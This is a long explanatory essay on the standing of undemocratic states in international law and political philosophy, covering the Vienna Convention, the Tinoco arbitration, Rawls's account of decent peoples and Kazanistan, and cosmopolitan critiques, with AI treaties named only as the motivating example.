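# Toleration of decent non-liberal societies in a just international order, and joint rule-making with one-party states on AI

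## Treaties, regimes and the question of equal standing

Philosophers of international justice, who study what countries and their people owe one another across borders, have long disagreed about what standing a just international order would give undemocratic countries. Some think it would accept certain undemocratic societies as equal members, with the same right as any democracy to make agreements and help write common rules. Others think it would at most put up with them. The dispute matters for any rule that needs signatures from both democracies and undemocratic countries. Proposed limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are an example, because China, one of the leading developers, is a one-party state.

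The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a concrete case involving an older technology. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Those members include Britain, whose voters can dismiss their government, and Vietnam, where the Communist Party allows no rival to compete for power. Vietnam ratified on 20 June 1980, according to AMP EID's *Viet Nam*, an entry in a database of policies on infectious disease. What, if anything, is morally wrong with these two governments promising each other to forgo a class of weapon?

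It is hard to name anyone who is harmed, since people in both countries are safer if both governments keep their word. But there are at least two reasons for unease. Vietnamese voters could not have removed the officials who made the promise, so it is not obvious whose promise it is. And by treating those officials as partners, Britain may give them respectability they have not earned at home.

### The legal default

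In the international law of treaties, a state's form of government makes almost no difference. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), whose preamble refers to cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". Under Article 6 every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, however it chooses its rulers. Under Article 7 heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state by virtue of their office, so a foreign negotiator need not ask how they gained that office. Under Article 26 a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, a principle lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. Under Article 27 a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. These obligations fall on the state, so they continue after the ministers who signed the treaty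 leave office.

Under Article 42, a state can challenge the validity of a treaty only on grounds that the convention provides. A treaty is void if one side obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the United Nations Charter. It is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule to which the community of states permits no exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* gives the prohibitions of genocide, piracy and slavery as examples. If a state's representative consents because of threats against him, his consent has no legal effect. A state may also challenge a treaty on grounds of error, fraud, or another state's bribery of its representative.

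The absence of democracy is not on the list. The closest ground is Article 46, which lets a state contest its consent to a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties. But this protects whatever constitution the state has. If a constitution gives the final say on treaties to a body that voters cannot remove, that body's approval satisfies Article 46 as well as a parliament's would.

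Several one-party states have joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has never ratified. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, the Dutch government's table of parties, lists accessions by China in 1997, Laos and Cuba in 1998 and Vietnam in 2001, and a US signature in 1970. The difference matters less because the State Department considers many of the convention's provisions customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) reproduces this position for American judges. The convention had 116 parties in May 2025, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, and the Dutch table shows three more accessions since.

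### The Tinoco arbitration

Lawyers had worked out the point about rulers and states well before 1969, and their standard example comes from Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the army and navy to seize power from President Alfredo González. He called an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution that June, and governed for two years without serious resistance. In August 1919 he resigned and left for Europe, and his government fell the next month. Costa Rica restored its old constitution, and in 1920 its Congress passed a Law of Nullities that cancelled every contract the executive had made with private persons under Tinoco. The law threatened losses for the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes of the Tinoco period, and for an oil company with a concession to explore half the country. Britain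 took up their claims, and the two governments asked William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had violated the constitution of 1871, so nothing it did could bind the country. Taft's 1923 award, published by the United Nations as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, rejected this. He reasoned that a revolution by its nature breaks the old constitution, so requiring a revolutionary government to respect it would be a contradiction in terms. His test was whether "all within its influence recognize its control", with no rival acting as a government in its place. Costa Rica added that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognise Tinoco. Taft replied that twenty other states had recognised him, and that Washington had refused because of the way he took power,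 which is weak evidence about whether he in fact governed.

Two features of the award limit the conclusions it can support. First, Taft was deciding about contracts with companies. On treaties, he only cited a passage from the jurist Edwin Borchard, who held that the treaties of a *de facto* government (one that rules in fact, whatever its legal title) are generally valid obligations of the state. Second, the test takes into account whether the governed acquiesce, but acquiescence is much less than consent. Tinoco had acquiescence at first, and even the committee that later called for his indictment admitted that the country had applauded his election. Costa Rica's lawyers protested that nobody could have removed him by ballot or unarmed opposition. Taft answered that the causes of his undisturbed rule were not important.

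The bank still lost. According to the award, its claim arose from $200,000 that it paid out in August 1919, when everyone knew that the regime was about to collapse. Half went to Tinoco for "expenses of representation" on his coming trip abroad. The other half went to his brother, whom he had just appointed minister to Italy, to cover four years of salary and legation costs in advance. Taft held that the bank had to show that it had provided the money to the government for legitimate government use, and that it must have known that this money was to support the two brothers as refugees. He awarded it only a $100,000 mortgage that the restored government had since obtained on the dead brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it contained tax exemptions that only the full Congress could grant under the 1917 constitution, and only the Chamber of Deputies had approved it. So a usurper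 could bind Costa Rica, but only by acts done for the state and within the powers that his own constitution allowed.

### Three attitudes and three questions

The foreign powers in this story disapproved of Tinoco in rather different ways. The United States refused him recognition and warned its citizens that it would not back claims arising from business with him, yet it discouraged his opponents from taking up arms. Britain refused recognition too, but gave its subjects no such warning and later went to arbitration over their bargains. Disapproval of a regime leaves at least three attitudes open, and much confusion comes from running them together:

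- *Leaving it alone*: using neither force nor sanctions to change how it governs itself.
- *Making deals with it*: exchanging promises where both sides gain, without passing any verdict on the regime.
- *Recognising it as an equal*: treating it as a member in good standing, whose voice counts as much as any other when countries settle common rules.

A democracy can exchange prisoners with a state it has imposed sanctions on, and it can leave a state alone while wanting nothing to do with it. The philosopher John Rawls used "toleration" to mean both leaving a society alone and recognising it as an equal, which is more than the word ordinarily means.

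"Recognition" has a narrower legal sense as well. *Recognizing States and Governments* (Naticchia 2005) lists what a political entity gains when other countries recognise it as a state: territorial integrity, freedom from interference, the power to make treaties, and the right to enforce law on its territory. Recognising a government is a separate act that accepts a particular group as the state's agent. China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba already have all of this, but legal capacity does not settle the philosophical dispute about whether they, or any state like them, deserve the respect due to an equal.

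A particular agreement raises three separate questions: whether an elected government may sign it, whether it is then binding, and on whom, and whether the undemocratic side has standing to help write the rules rather than only accept or reject a text others drafted. A government can be wrong to sign an agreement and still be obliged to carry it out. A state can also be bound by a treaty it did not help write, as Vietnam is by the Biological Weapons Convention, which it ratified when the text was eight years old.

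Treaty law makes the same distinction. The Vienna Convention defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, and a "contracting State" as one that has consented to be bound by it. A state can be one without being the other. The distinction weakens after a state joins, because Article 40 gives every contracting state the right to take part in negotiating amendments unless the treaty provides otherwise. A country that had no part in writing the original treaty can therefore help write the next version. A democracy that wants a one-party state to follow the rules but not help write them would have to make sure the treaty excludes that right.

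Helping to write a treaty also affects who may complain about it afterwards. Suttle (2023), in *Evaluating International Agreements*, distinguishes between asking whether a treaty is valid law, asking whether anyone has a moral reason to obey it, and criticising its content as unfair or unworkable. People who criticise a treaty's content are often told "you agreed to this", as British ministers were when they attacked the Brexit terms they had negotiated. Suttle thinks this reply has some force against a party that helped write the treaty, because that party is condemning its own work, but only under demanding conditions. Whoever makes the reply must not have secured the other side's agreement by wronging it or threatening to. His examples are mostly about trade, but the reasoning also applies to security. If democracies wrote limits on a technology and used unjust threats to make a one-party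 state sign, they could hardly cite its signature when it later called the limits unfair.

### Legitimacy, ideal theory and one-party states

Validity, then, differs from legitimacy. A rule-maker is legitimate if it has a right to make rules and that right gives those it addresses a moral reason to comply. Political scientists often use the word to mean that people widely accept an authority. Judging by the applause, Tinoco had acceptance in 1917, but that does not settle whether he had any right to rule. For treaties and the bodies they create, lawyers treat a state's consent as sufficient unless a peremptory norm stands in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few theorists, if any, are content with that as a moral answer, partly because so many of the consenting governments are undemocratic. It adds that relying on the consent of such governments is virtually unavoidable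 in the most important global treaties.

How much that matters depends on whether the question belongs to ideal or nonideal theory. Ideal theory studies what justice requires, assuming that everyone complies with it and conditions are favourable, while nonideal theory studies what to do when some do not comply or conditions are bad. Whether a perfectly just world would include one-party states as equal members is a question in ideal theory. Even if it would not, signing a weapons treaty with existing one-party states could still be justified, because that is a question in nonideal theory.

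Naticchia's argument about recognition is nonideal in this sense. He rejects the view that only entities meeting minimal requirements of justice should count as states, and argues that other countries should grant recognition wherever it best promotes global peace and justice. He points out that a standard including even minimal democracy would have barred Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria from implementing the United Nations sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait itself would have failed, since only about 3.5 per cent of its population could vote. Of the 14,020 African peacekeepers serving the United Nations in May 2004, only 2,574 came from countries that met a weaker standard. These cases suggest that a strict rule would have serious drawbacks, but someone could accept every figure and still deny the excluded governments equal standing, because the cases do not show that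 those governments had any claim of their own to be included.

In a one-party state, a single party holds power, by law or in practice, and no other may compete for it. Other parties may exist, as several do in China, so long as they do not contend for government. A country where one party keeps winning elections that its rivals are free to win is not a one-party state. Neither is Saudi Arabia, an undemocratic monarchy without parties, and neither was Costa Rica under Tinoco. The term describes how a country allocates power, not how it treats its people, whether it consults them, or how it behaves abroad, and most philosophical accounts hold that a country's standing should depend on those other matters.

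### Four positions

Rawls held that liberal societies should accept non-liberal societies as equals if they are "decent", meaning peaceful, respectful of basic human rights, and governed with some real consultation of their members. Cosmopolitans, who treat individuals rather than states as the ultimate units of moral concern, object that a government which denies its own members an equal say has no claim to equal standing abroad. Writers of the English School, a tradition in the study of international relations, hold that order among states depends on rules that different kinds of regimes can share, whether or not those regimes are just at home. A fourth group judges an international rule by how states negotiated it and what it does for the people it affects, and treats the character of the signatory governments as one consideration among several.

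## Rawls's argument for accepting decent non-liberal peoples

A liberal state asks its citizens to accept fair terms with people of other religions and philosophies of life, and within those terms it leaves their beliefs alone. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued that liberal societies should take a similar attitude to certain societies that are not liberal. He thought that if they demanded that every society become liberal, they would fail to show other societies the tolerance they show their own citizens. The book reworks a much shorter essay of the same title (Rawls 1993), which he said had never satisfied him.

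Rawls wrote *The Law of Peoples* as an account of the foreign policy of a liberal society. He considered the viewpoint of decent societies to check that liberal principles of foreign policy would seem reasonable to them, and he denied that he was telling them how to govern themselves. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, reads the book as a theory of international peace and stability first, and of justice second. Rawls believed that liberal democracy was superior to other forms of society, and he did not defend non-liberal government. He asked what people who share that belief owe to societies that do not.

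### Peoples and the five kinds of society

Rawls spoke of "peoples", where most writers on international politics speak of states. A state, as he used the word, pursues power, wealth, territory or prestige without considering whether its terms are fair to others. A people also has a government, but its members feel that they belong together, and it has a moral character, in that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them if they do the same. It still has interests, such as its territory and security, and it wants other peoples to respect it as an equal. Unlike a state, it is ready to give them the same respect.

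Rawls denied peoples two traditional powers of sovereignty, the right to go to war for reasons of policy and the right to do as they liked with their own populations. He called the principles that set these limits the "law of peoples". They are a standard for judging international law, the treaties and customs that lawyers study.

He sorted societies into five kinds:

| Kind of society | What marks it | How liberal and decent peoples should treat it |
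|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | A reasonably just constitutional democracy | As equal members |
| Decent peoples | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of human rights, and open to a substantial political role for their members | As equal members |
| Outlaw states | Aggression, or violation of human rights | Refuse to tolerate them, press them to change, and in grave cases intervene |
| Burdened societies | Historical, social or economic conditions that make a liberal or decent regime difficult or impossible | Help them to establish one |
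| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect for most human rights, but no meaningful political role for their members | Respect their right of self-defence, without counting them as well-ordered |

Rawls called liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered", and together they make up his Society of Peoples. A state that violates the rights of a minority as a matter of policy is an outlaw state, even if it is peaceful.

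Rawls did not require a society to be democratic to qualify for full membership, but he did require its people to have a real part in political decisions. Benevolent absolutism is the clearest example of a society that does not meet this requirement. Such a society may be peaceful and treat its people kindly, and it has the right to defend itself against invasion. It falls short of full membership only because its rulers consult nobody.

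### The criteria of decency

A society must meet two criteria to be decent. The first is that it has no aggressive aims toward other societies and pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may have an official religion and may want more influence in the world, but it must seek that influence without taking away other societies' independence or liberties. The leading European powers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries would have failed this criterion because they fought wars over religion.

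The second criterion concerns the legal system at home, and it has three parts. The first part is that the law secures human rights for everyone. Rawls kept the list short:

- life, which includes the means of subsistence as well as security;
- liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- personal property;
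- formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases alike.

Rawls argued that nobody could reject this list of rights as peculiarly Western. He wrote that where a state regularly violates these rights, people obey commands because they are forced to, as slaves do, and there is no social cooperation of any kind.

Rawls's list of human rights is much shorter than the one in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. He accepted the Declaration's Articles 3 to 18 as human rights proper, pending some questions of interpretation, and added the bans on genocide and apartheid. He classed Article 1, which holds that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, points out that Rawls left out Article 19, on freedom of expression, and Article 20, on peaceful assembly and association. In 1993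 Rawls had still counted freedom of association among the basic rights that any well-ordered society must uphold.

The second part is that the law imposes genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory. People must be able to see these duties as fitting their society's idea of justice, and not merely as orders backed by force. It is enough that they are responsible members of their groups who can tell right from wrong as their society understands it, even if they do not see themselves as equal citizens.

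The third part requires judges and others who administer the law to believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law is guided by a "common good idea of justice", meaning that it takes into account the fundamental interests of everyone in society. They show this belief by defending the state's orders in public, for example in court. The belief is unreasonable, however sincere, if the state systematically violates human rights. Rawls adapted this part and the one before it from the legal philosopher Philip Soper.

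Rawls set out the criteria for decency, explained them, and left readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance, rather than deriving his position from a definition of decency. He conjectured that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept such a society. The criteria changed between his 1993 essay and the book. The essay gave three requirements for what he called "well-ordered hierarchical societies", and the third was respect for human rights. He thought it followed from the second, because no official could reasonably believe that the law served the common good while the state violated those rights. In the book he made human rights an explicit condition.

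### Kazanistan and the consultation hierarchy

Members of a decent people have a political role through what Rawls called a decent consultation hierarchy. He illustrated it with Kazanistan, an imaginary and idealised Muslim country that appears in the book but not the essay. Kazanistan does not separate religion from the state, and only Muslims may hold its higher political and judicial offices, though non-Muslims can serve in the higher ranks of the army. Followers of other religions may practise them without fear, and the government encourages them to have a cultural life of their own. The country's minorities have lived there for generations, as a result of old conquests or immigration. Its rulers have not sought an empire, partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral duty rather than a military one.

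Kazanistan consults people as members of groups, whereas a liberal democracy gives each citizen a vote. Rawls took a possible justification for this from Hegel. On this view, citizens who vote as separate individuals tend to think mostly about their private economic concerns, while people who speak for an estate, a corporation or an association consider the broader interests of political life. Rawls offered this as something a decent people might sincerely believe, but did not endorse it.

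Consultation in Kazanistan satisfies six guidelines quite closely:

1. The government must consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people must belong to a group.
3. A body must represent each group, and must include at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views and claims of every body they consult. If called upon, judges and other officials must explain and justify the decision.
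5. The decision should fit the country's special priorities, one of which is to establish a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the fair terms of that cooperation should be explicit.

To extend the example, suppose the rulers want every shop to close on Fridays. Christian shopkeepers, who already close on Sundays, would lose a second day's trade. Under the first three guidelines, a body that includes some Christians must have a chance to object, and Rawls imagined assemblies where such bodies meet members of the government. The rulers may go ahead anyway, since Islam has a favoured place among the country's priorities. But they must answer the objection on its merits, and may not dismiss the Christians as incompetent to understand the matter. If the Christians are dissatisfied, they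 can protest again and explain why, and the rulers must then reply more fully, but the Christians cannot vote the rulers out.

A hearing of this kind matters only if it can change the outcome, and Rawls said that it may. He imagined that dissent in Kazanistan had led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after judges agreed that existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of justice. When a group has been oppressed, as women often have, he suggested that most members of the bodies representing it be chosen from those whose rights had been violated. He also recognized that some consultation fails this test, noting that in Islamic political history a caliph often consulted his subjects to secure their loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was.

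Rawls did not specify in the guidelines how a group's representatives are chosen, although he called the bodies "elected" in a later summary. He allowed dissent only within the basic framework of the society's common good idea of justice. It is unclear how Kazanistan would have to respond to a minority that rejected part of that framework, for instance by demanding that non-Muslims be allowed to hold the highest offices.

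### What a decent society may and may not do

Much of what Kazanistan does would be unlawful in a liberal democracy. It gives one religion legal privileges and closes high office to people of other faiths. Its people have liberty of conscience, but not equal liberty. Rawls accepted this because he thought many traditional religious doctrines fall between fully reasonable ones, which grant full and equal liberty of conscience, and fully unreasonable ones, which deny it entirely. He called these doctrines "not fully unreasonable" and considered that enough for decency.

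Rawls still forbids a decent society to persecute any religion, or to deny its followers the conditions they need to practise it in peace and without fear. Its officials must answer dissent, because otherwise the regime would be merely paternalistic. It must also let people leave, and help them to do so when feasible, since some members may have less religious freedom than others. Critics could say that a right to emigrate is pointless if no other country has to let you in. Rawls replied that many rights depend on other people in this way, such as the right to marry, which requires finding someone who agrees.

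Rawls asked whether one can coherently imagine a society that meets these conditions, and whether liberal peoples should tolerate it if it existed. He did not claim that any country meets them, but he thought that something like Kazanistan could exist, and pointed to the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent. But he granted that his critics might be right that only democracies protect even the basic human rights. If history and social theory showed that hierarchical regimes always or nearly always violate these rights, he wrote, "the case for liberal democracy is made". His argument therefore depends partly on facts about real governments, which a later section examines. He also allowed that there might be decent peoples without a consultation hierarchy, but did not try to describe them.

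### The original position among peoples

Even if Kazanistan deserves some respect, that does not settle which rules it and a liberal democracy should live by. Rawls answered this question with a thought experiment he had developed for a single society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In it, representatives of the citizens meet to choose the basic principles of their society. A "veil of ignorance" hides from them facts that could bias the choice, such as the religion of the people they represent. A representative who does not know whether her clients are Catholics or atheists has no reason to favour either. Rawls called this situation the original position. The meeting is hypothetical, and is meant to show which principles people would regard as fair if they could not tailor them to their own advantage.

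In the international version, the representatives speak for whole peoples. Rawls began with liberal peoples only. Their representatives know that conditions are good enough for democracy, but they don't know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources, or its level of economic development. Someone who might be speaking for Luxembourg or for the United States would be wary of a rule that let the strong do as they pleased.

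The representatives choose eight principles:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
2. Peoples must observe treaties and undertakings.
3. Peoples are equal, and they are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples must not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may defend themselves, but may not start a war for any other reason.
6. Peoples must honour human rights.
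7. Peoples must observe certain restrictions in how they conduct a war.
8. Peoples must assist others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

Rawls's 1993 list had only seven principles. He already held that richer societies had duties of assistance, but he did not yet make them a separate principle. Neither list was meant to be complete. The principle of non-intervention, for instance, does not protect a state that gravely violates human rights.

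In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls gave the representatives only the eight principles, which he took from the history and practice of international law, whereas in *A Theory of Justice* they had compared several rival theories. He held that they would consider the advantages of equality among peoples, see no reason to depart from the principles, and debate only how to interpret them. He mentioned two alternatives that they would reject. One is utilitarianism, which would require peoples to produce the greatest total benefit. The representatives would reject it because no people is prepared, as a first principle, to let gains for others outweigh hardships for itself. The other is the old rule that a state may go to war in pursuit of its own interests.

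Decent peoples then go through the exercise separately. The first criterion of decency requires them to be non-aggressive and to respect the civic order of other peoples, so their representatives accept equal standing as fair. The second requires them to have an idea of the common good, so the representatives try to protect their members' human rights and good, along with the people's security and independence. Decent peoples also value trade and want help in times of need. Rawls concluded that they would adopt the same eight principles.

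Rawls therefore applied the original position twice to a liberal people, first to settle its domestic principles and then its principles abroad, but applied it to a decent people only for the second purpose. He did not use it to design Kazanistan's domestic institutions because the domestic version treats everyone as a free and equal citizen, which is a liberal idea that Kazanistan does not share. He rejected a single worldwide original position of individuals for a similar reason. In the essay he wrote that it would make the basis of the law of peoples "too narrow", a judgement that cosmopolitans dispute.

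Liberal peoples have already settled the list of principles when decent peoples consider it, and decent peoples agree to it without changing a word. Rawls would not have seen this as a defect, since he wanted to find out whether liberal principles were acceptable to others, and in the essay he stressed that no society imposes obligations on another in this procedure. But endorsing eight very general principles is not the same as writing a treaty together. Rawls came closest to joint drafting in a brief remark in the book about regional associations and federations. He thought it made sense to imagine liberal and decent peoples together in one original position when they form one of these. Presumably, neither side would then find the text already settled.

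### Why a decent people's agreements bind

The second and third principles together explain why a liberal people must take a decent people's promises seriously. Under the third, a decent people is an equal party to any agreement that binds it, so a treaty is its own undertaking and not a term imposed by stronger countries. The second requires every party to keep the treaty. Liberal peoples accept both principles, and neither mentions elections, so they cannot excuse a breach by saying that the other side's officials had no electoral mandate.

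The law of treaties already leads to a similar result, but Rawls added a moral reason. Peoples offer each other terms that they sincerely believe the others could accept as equals, and they keep those terms even when they could gain by breaking them. Members in good standing also owe one another what he called a duty of civility, which requires them to explain their actions with reasons that other peoples can share. Under this duty, Kazanistan may not justify its position in a fisheries dispute by citing scripture that the other country does not accept, and a liberal country may not simply tell Kazanistan that liberal countries know best.

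Rawls listed the principle about treaties without arguing for it separately, but one can infer from his account of government whose promise a treaty is. He described a government as "the representative and effective agent of a people". That description is plausible in a decent society, where officials have to consult every group and answer objections, but much less so in a benevolent absolutism, where the rulers can sign any treaty without hearing from anyone. A later section discusses whether consultation without a vote is enough to bind the individuals who lost the argument.

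Rawls said little about particular treaties, but he did discuss weapons. He expected that liberal and decent peoples could fairly easily ban nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction among themselves, because they have no reason to fight each other. But he wrote that as long as there are outlaw states, some nuclear weapons must remain to keep those states at bay. So two peoples that trust each other completely may still be unable to give up a weapon because neither trusts a third party.

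### The reasons for respect

The construction assumes that a decent people deserves to participate as an equal. In 1993 Rawls admitted that he had not tried to argue for this. He had taken it as clear that liberal societies would accept other societies that met his requirements, but he gave reasons in the book.

Rawls agreed with some liberals that non-liberal societies do not treat people as truly free and equal. He rejected their conclusion that such societies are therefore always open to some form of sanction, because it presupposes the point in dispute, that failing to be liberal is enough to make a society a proper target.

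His own reasons are scattered over several sections of the book, and Shang collects many of them. They can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-determination, within limits, is an important good for a people, and it is good for individuals to belong to their own culture and take part in its public life.
2. Groups can deserve equal treatment from one another even if they do not treat their own members equally.
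3. Contempt for a decent people would wound the self-respect of the people and its members and lead to bitterness, so liberal peoples need strong reasons to deny it respect. They cannot appeal to violations of human rights or a lack of consultation, since a decent people is guilty of neither.
4. Decent societies can reform from within, and they are more likely to do so if others respect them.
5. Therefore, liberal peoples should tolerate decent peoples, as equals and not merely by leaving them alone.

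Premise 1 is easier to accept if the people really have some part in determining how they live. Shang draws on the philosopher David Reidy, who argues that outsiders should respect a political order whose members shape it through their own moral and political agency. Reidy points out that if only societies with modern democratic rights could claim protection from coercion, England and the United States would have had no such claim at the end of the nineteenth century, and other states could have used force or economic pressure to win women the vote. Most people would find that hard to accept. But Shang also notes that this defence relies heavily on dissent and on officials who respond to it, while Rawls's list of human rights omits the rights to express and organise dissent. A government that kept the procedures but quietly frightened people out of using them would lose its claim under premise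 1, and checking it against Rawls's list would do little to reveal this.

Rawls supported premise 2 by analogy with churches and universities. The Catholic Church is hierarchical and Congregational churches govern themselves more equally, but a government that consults churches about policy can reasonably treat the two as equals. Similarly, one university may choose its president by consulting recognised groups, while another gives every member a vote, including undergraduates. These examples show that it is coherent to treat bodies as equals even when some are less equal internally, although some critics had suggested otherwise. They do not show that such treatment is required, and it is usually easier to leave a church or university than a country. That may be one reason the right to emigrate matters so much in Rawls's account.

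The third premise is about the relationship between peoples as much as how each side feels. Rawls considered mutual respect part of the basic structure of international society, and thought that contempt on one side and resentment on the other "can only cause damage". He also argued that decent societies have features that deserve respect, such as a legal system that protects human rights and officials who must give reasons, and that these would count against sanctions even if liberals could be sure that sanctions would work.

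Premise 4 has the least support. Rawls wrote that a decent society "may be more likely" to see the advantages of liberal institutions if liberal peoples respect it, and that liberals who are confident in their own institutions should expect this. His only example of reform in a decent society is the change in women's rights in Kazanistan, a country he invented. If respect had no effect on whether decent societies liberalised, the other three premises would still give liberals some reason to accept them. The argument would face a more serious problem if respect slowed reform, because Rawls would then have to say that mutual respect justifies delaying equal rights for some people.

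Rawls conceded that, by liberal principles, a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just, since some people in it lack equal liberties. But he held that mutual respect and a political climate that encourages reform override this lack of liberal justice. His view relies on a distinction between how a people treats other peoples and how it treats its own members. Kazanistan, his imagined example of a decent people, can be entirely just in the first respect and fall short in the second.

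Toleration in this sense still allows citizens of liberal societies to criticise Kazanistan as harshly as they like and to raise private money to promote liberal reform. A decent people may also ask an international lender for funds to reform its institutions. But Rawls thought a liberal government should not subsidise other peoples to become more liberal, because decent societies should decide their own future and liberal foreign policy should not appear coercive.

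### Two kinds of stability

An agreement between peoples can last for different reasons. Two rivals may both observe a ban on a weapon because each fears how the other would respond to cheating. Rawls called this kind of peace a *modus vivendi*, a balance of forces that holds only for the time being. If one side becomes much stronger or finds a way to cheat without being caught, it no longer has a reason to comply. Rawls contrasted this with "stability for the right reasons", in which peoples keep to the rules partly because they accept them as fair, and continue to do so as their fortunes change.

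He thought the first could turn into the second through a process he called moral learning. When peoples honour common rules for some time, and each can see that the others intend to comply, they begin to trust one another. They also notice that the rules benefit them, and gradually come to accept them as an ideal of conduct. The process depends on the peoples having the right moral character. Rawls wrote in the essay that law-abiding societies can achieve a *modus vivendi* at best with expansionist outlaw regimes.

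Rawls's evidence that such stability is possible comes from democracies. Citing the political scientist Michael Doyle, he observed that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. He thought this was because they are satisfied: they have no state religion to spread and no wish to rule others, and they can get what they lack through trade. If he was right, this supports his hopes for liberal peoples, but it is not direct evidence about Kazanistan. In the essay, Rawls acknowledged this gap, adding "without argument or evidence, but hoping it seems plausible" that non-liberal members would honour the law of peoples for much the same reasons as liberal ones.

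Decent peoples are peaceful by definition, because a society that attacks its neighbours fails the first criterion of decency. The definition therefore conceals the empirical question of whether societies that respect human rights and consult their members, but are not democracies, also tend to keep the peace. Förster tried to extend the democratic peace to such societies. She concluded that the idea was theoretically well founded but the evidence for it was rather weak, because she had found only three countries she was prepared to call decent.

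## The cosmopolitan argument against equal standing

Rawls accepted that some individuals in a world of liberal and decent peoples would lack equal liberties, and he thought that mutual respect between peoples justified this. Cosmopolitans object that those individuals never agreed to go without equal liberties. In their view, a society's standing abroad should depend on how it treats each of its members.

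Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, uses a distinction from the political theorist David Miller to explain how Rawls differs from his cosmopolitan critics. Rawls accepted weak cosmopolitanism, which requires every society to respect its members' basic rights. His critics hold the strong version, which requires that every person be a free and equal citizen of her own country, and no decent non-liberal society can meet that requirement.

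### The dissenter's complaint

Kazanistan's law bars Christians from its highest office. If a Christian who wants the office objects, officials must give her a reasoned answer, but they can still refuse, and she cannot vote them out. Rawls would agree with his critics that, by liberal standards, her country treats her unjustly.

They disagree about what follows for other countries. Once liberal governments accept Kazanistan as an equal, they may not impose sanctions on it or pay it to reform, and on Tan's reading they may not even take sides in its internal disputes. Because Kazanistan satisfies the law of peoples, she has no complaint that international society must consider. Cosmopolitans think she could reasonably reject these terms, because other countries would respect her government as an equal while it denies her the same respect.

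Tan emphasizes how a decent society channels dissent. He imagines women who object to their subordinate position but may do so only through male heads of household, or through religious or tribal leaders, so that the hierarchy they object to controls how they object. This is a little unfair to Rawls, who wanted most of an oppressed group's representatives to come from those whose rights had been violated. But a milder problem remains, because even women who speak for themselves must argue within their society's common good idea of justice, which may be what they reject.

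Tan would be suspicious if nobody in a decent society complained, since a tyranny that had successfully indoctrinated its subjects would look much the same from outside. He does not accept that cosmopolitans must wait for a dissenter to appear before asking questions.

Tan wants to move the acceptance of Kazanistan from ideal to nonideal theory. He thinks liberal peoples may have to accommodate decent peoples for now, but that a fully just world would contain only liberal societies and foreign policy should aim at that world. He does not conclude that liberal states should force Kazanistan to change. For Rawls, a world that includes Kazanistan may already be as good as international justice requires.

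### Tolerating doctrines and tolerating governments

Rawls presented his view as an extension of the toleration that liberal states practise at home. Tan's best-known objection is that the two cases are not alike. A liberal state lets a church refuse to ordain women but does not let it stop women from voting in national elections. Toleration at home covers religious, moral and philosophical doctrines, none of which may replace the state's liberal political institutions. Abroad, Rawls extended toleration to non-liberal political institutions. If a party in a liberal country proposed Kazanistan's religious test for high office, liberals would have to oppose it, so Tan asks why they should treat the same test as acceptable in another country.

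A second difference is that leaving a society is harder than leaving a church. A woman who leaves her church is still a citizen protected by the courts, but a woman who leaves Kazanistan has no wider membership to fall back on. She also leaves behind her family and the language and culture she grew up with. Rawls himself called leaving one's country "a grave step" in *Political Liberalism* (1993), his book on how citizens with deep religious and philosophical disagreements can share principles of justice.

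Refugee law would not help her either. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a decent people by definition persecutes nobody. As Tan points out, granting her refugee status would imply that her state had treated her unjustly, which would contradict Rawls's view that decent peoples satisfy the requirements of global justice.

Critics who accept the disanalogy disagree about its source. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, blamed political liberalism's idea of toleration itself, not just Rawls's application of it. Neufeld (2005), in *Civic respect, political liberalism, and non-liberal societies*, thinks Rawls did misapply it. Neufeld holds that political liberalism rests on equal "civic respect" for citizens, that toleration is secondary, and that a liberal who starts from civic respect has no reason to treat decent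 hierarchical societies as equals.

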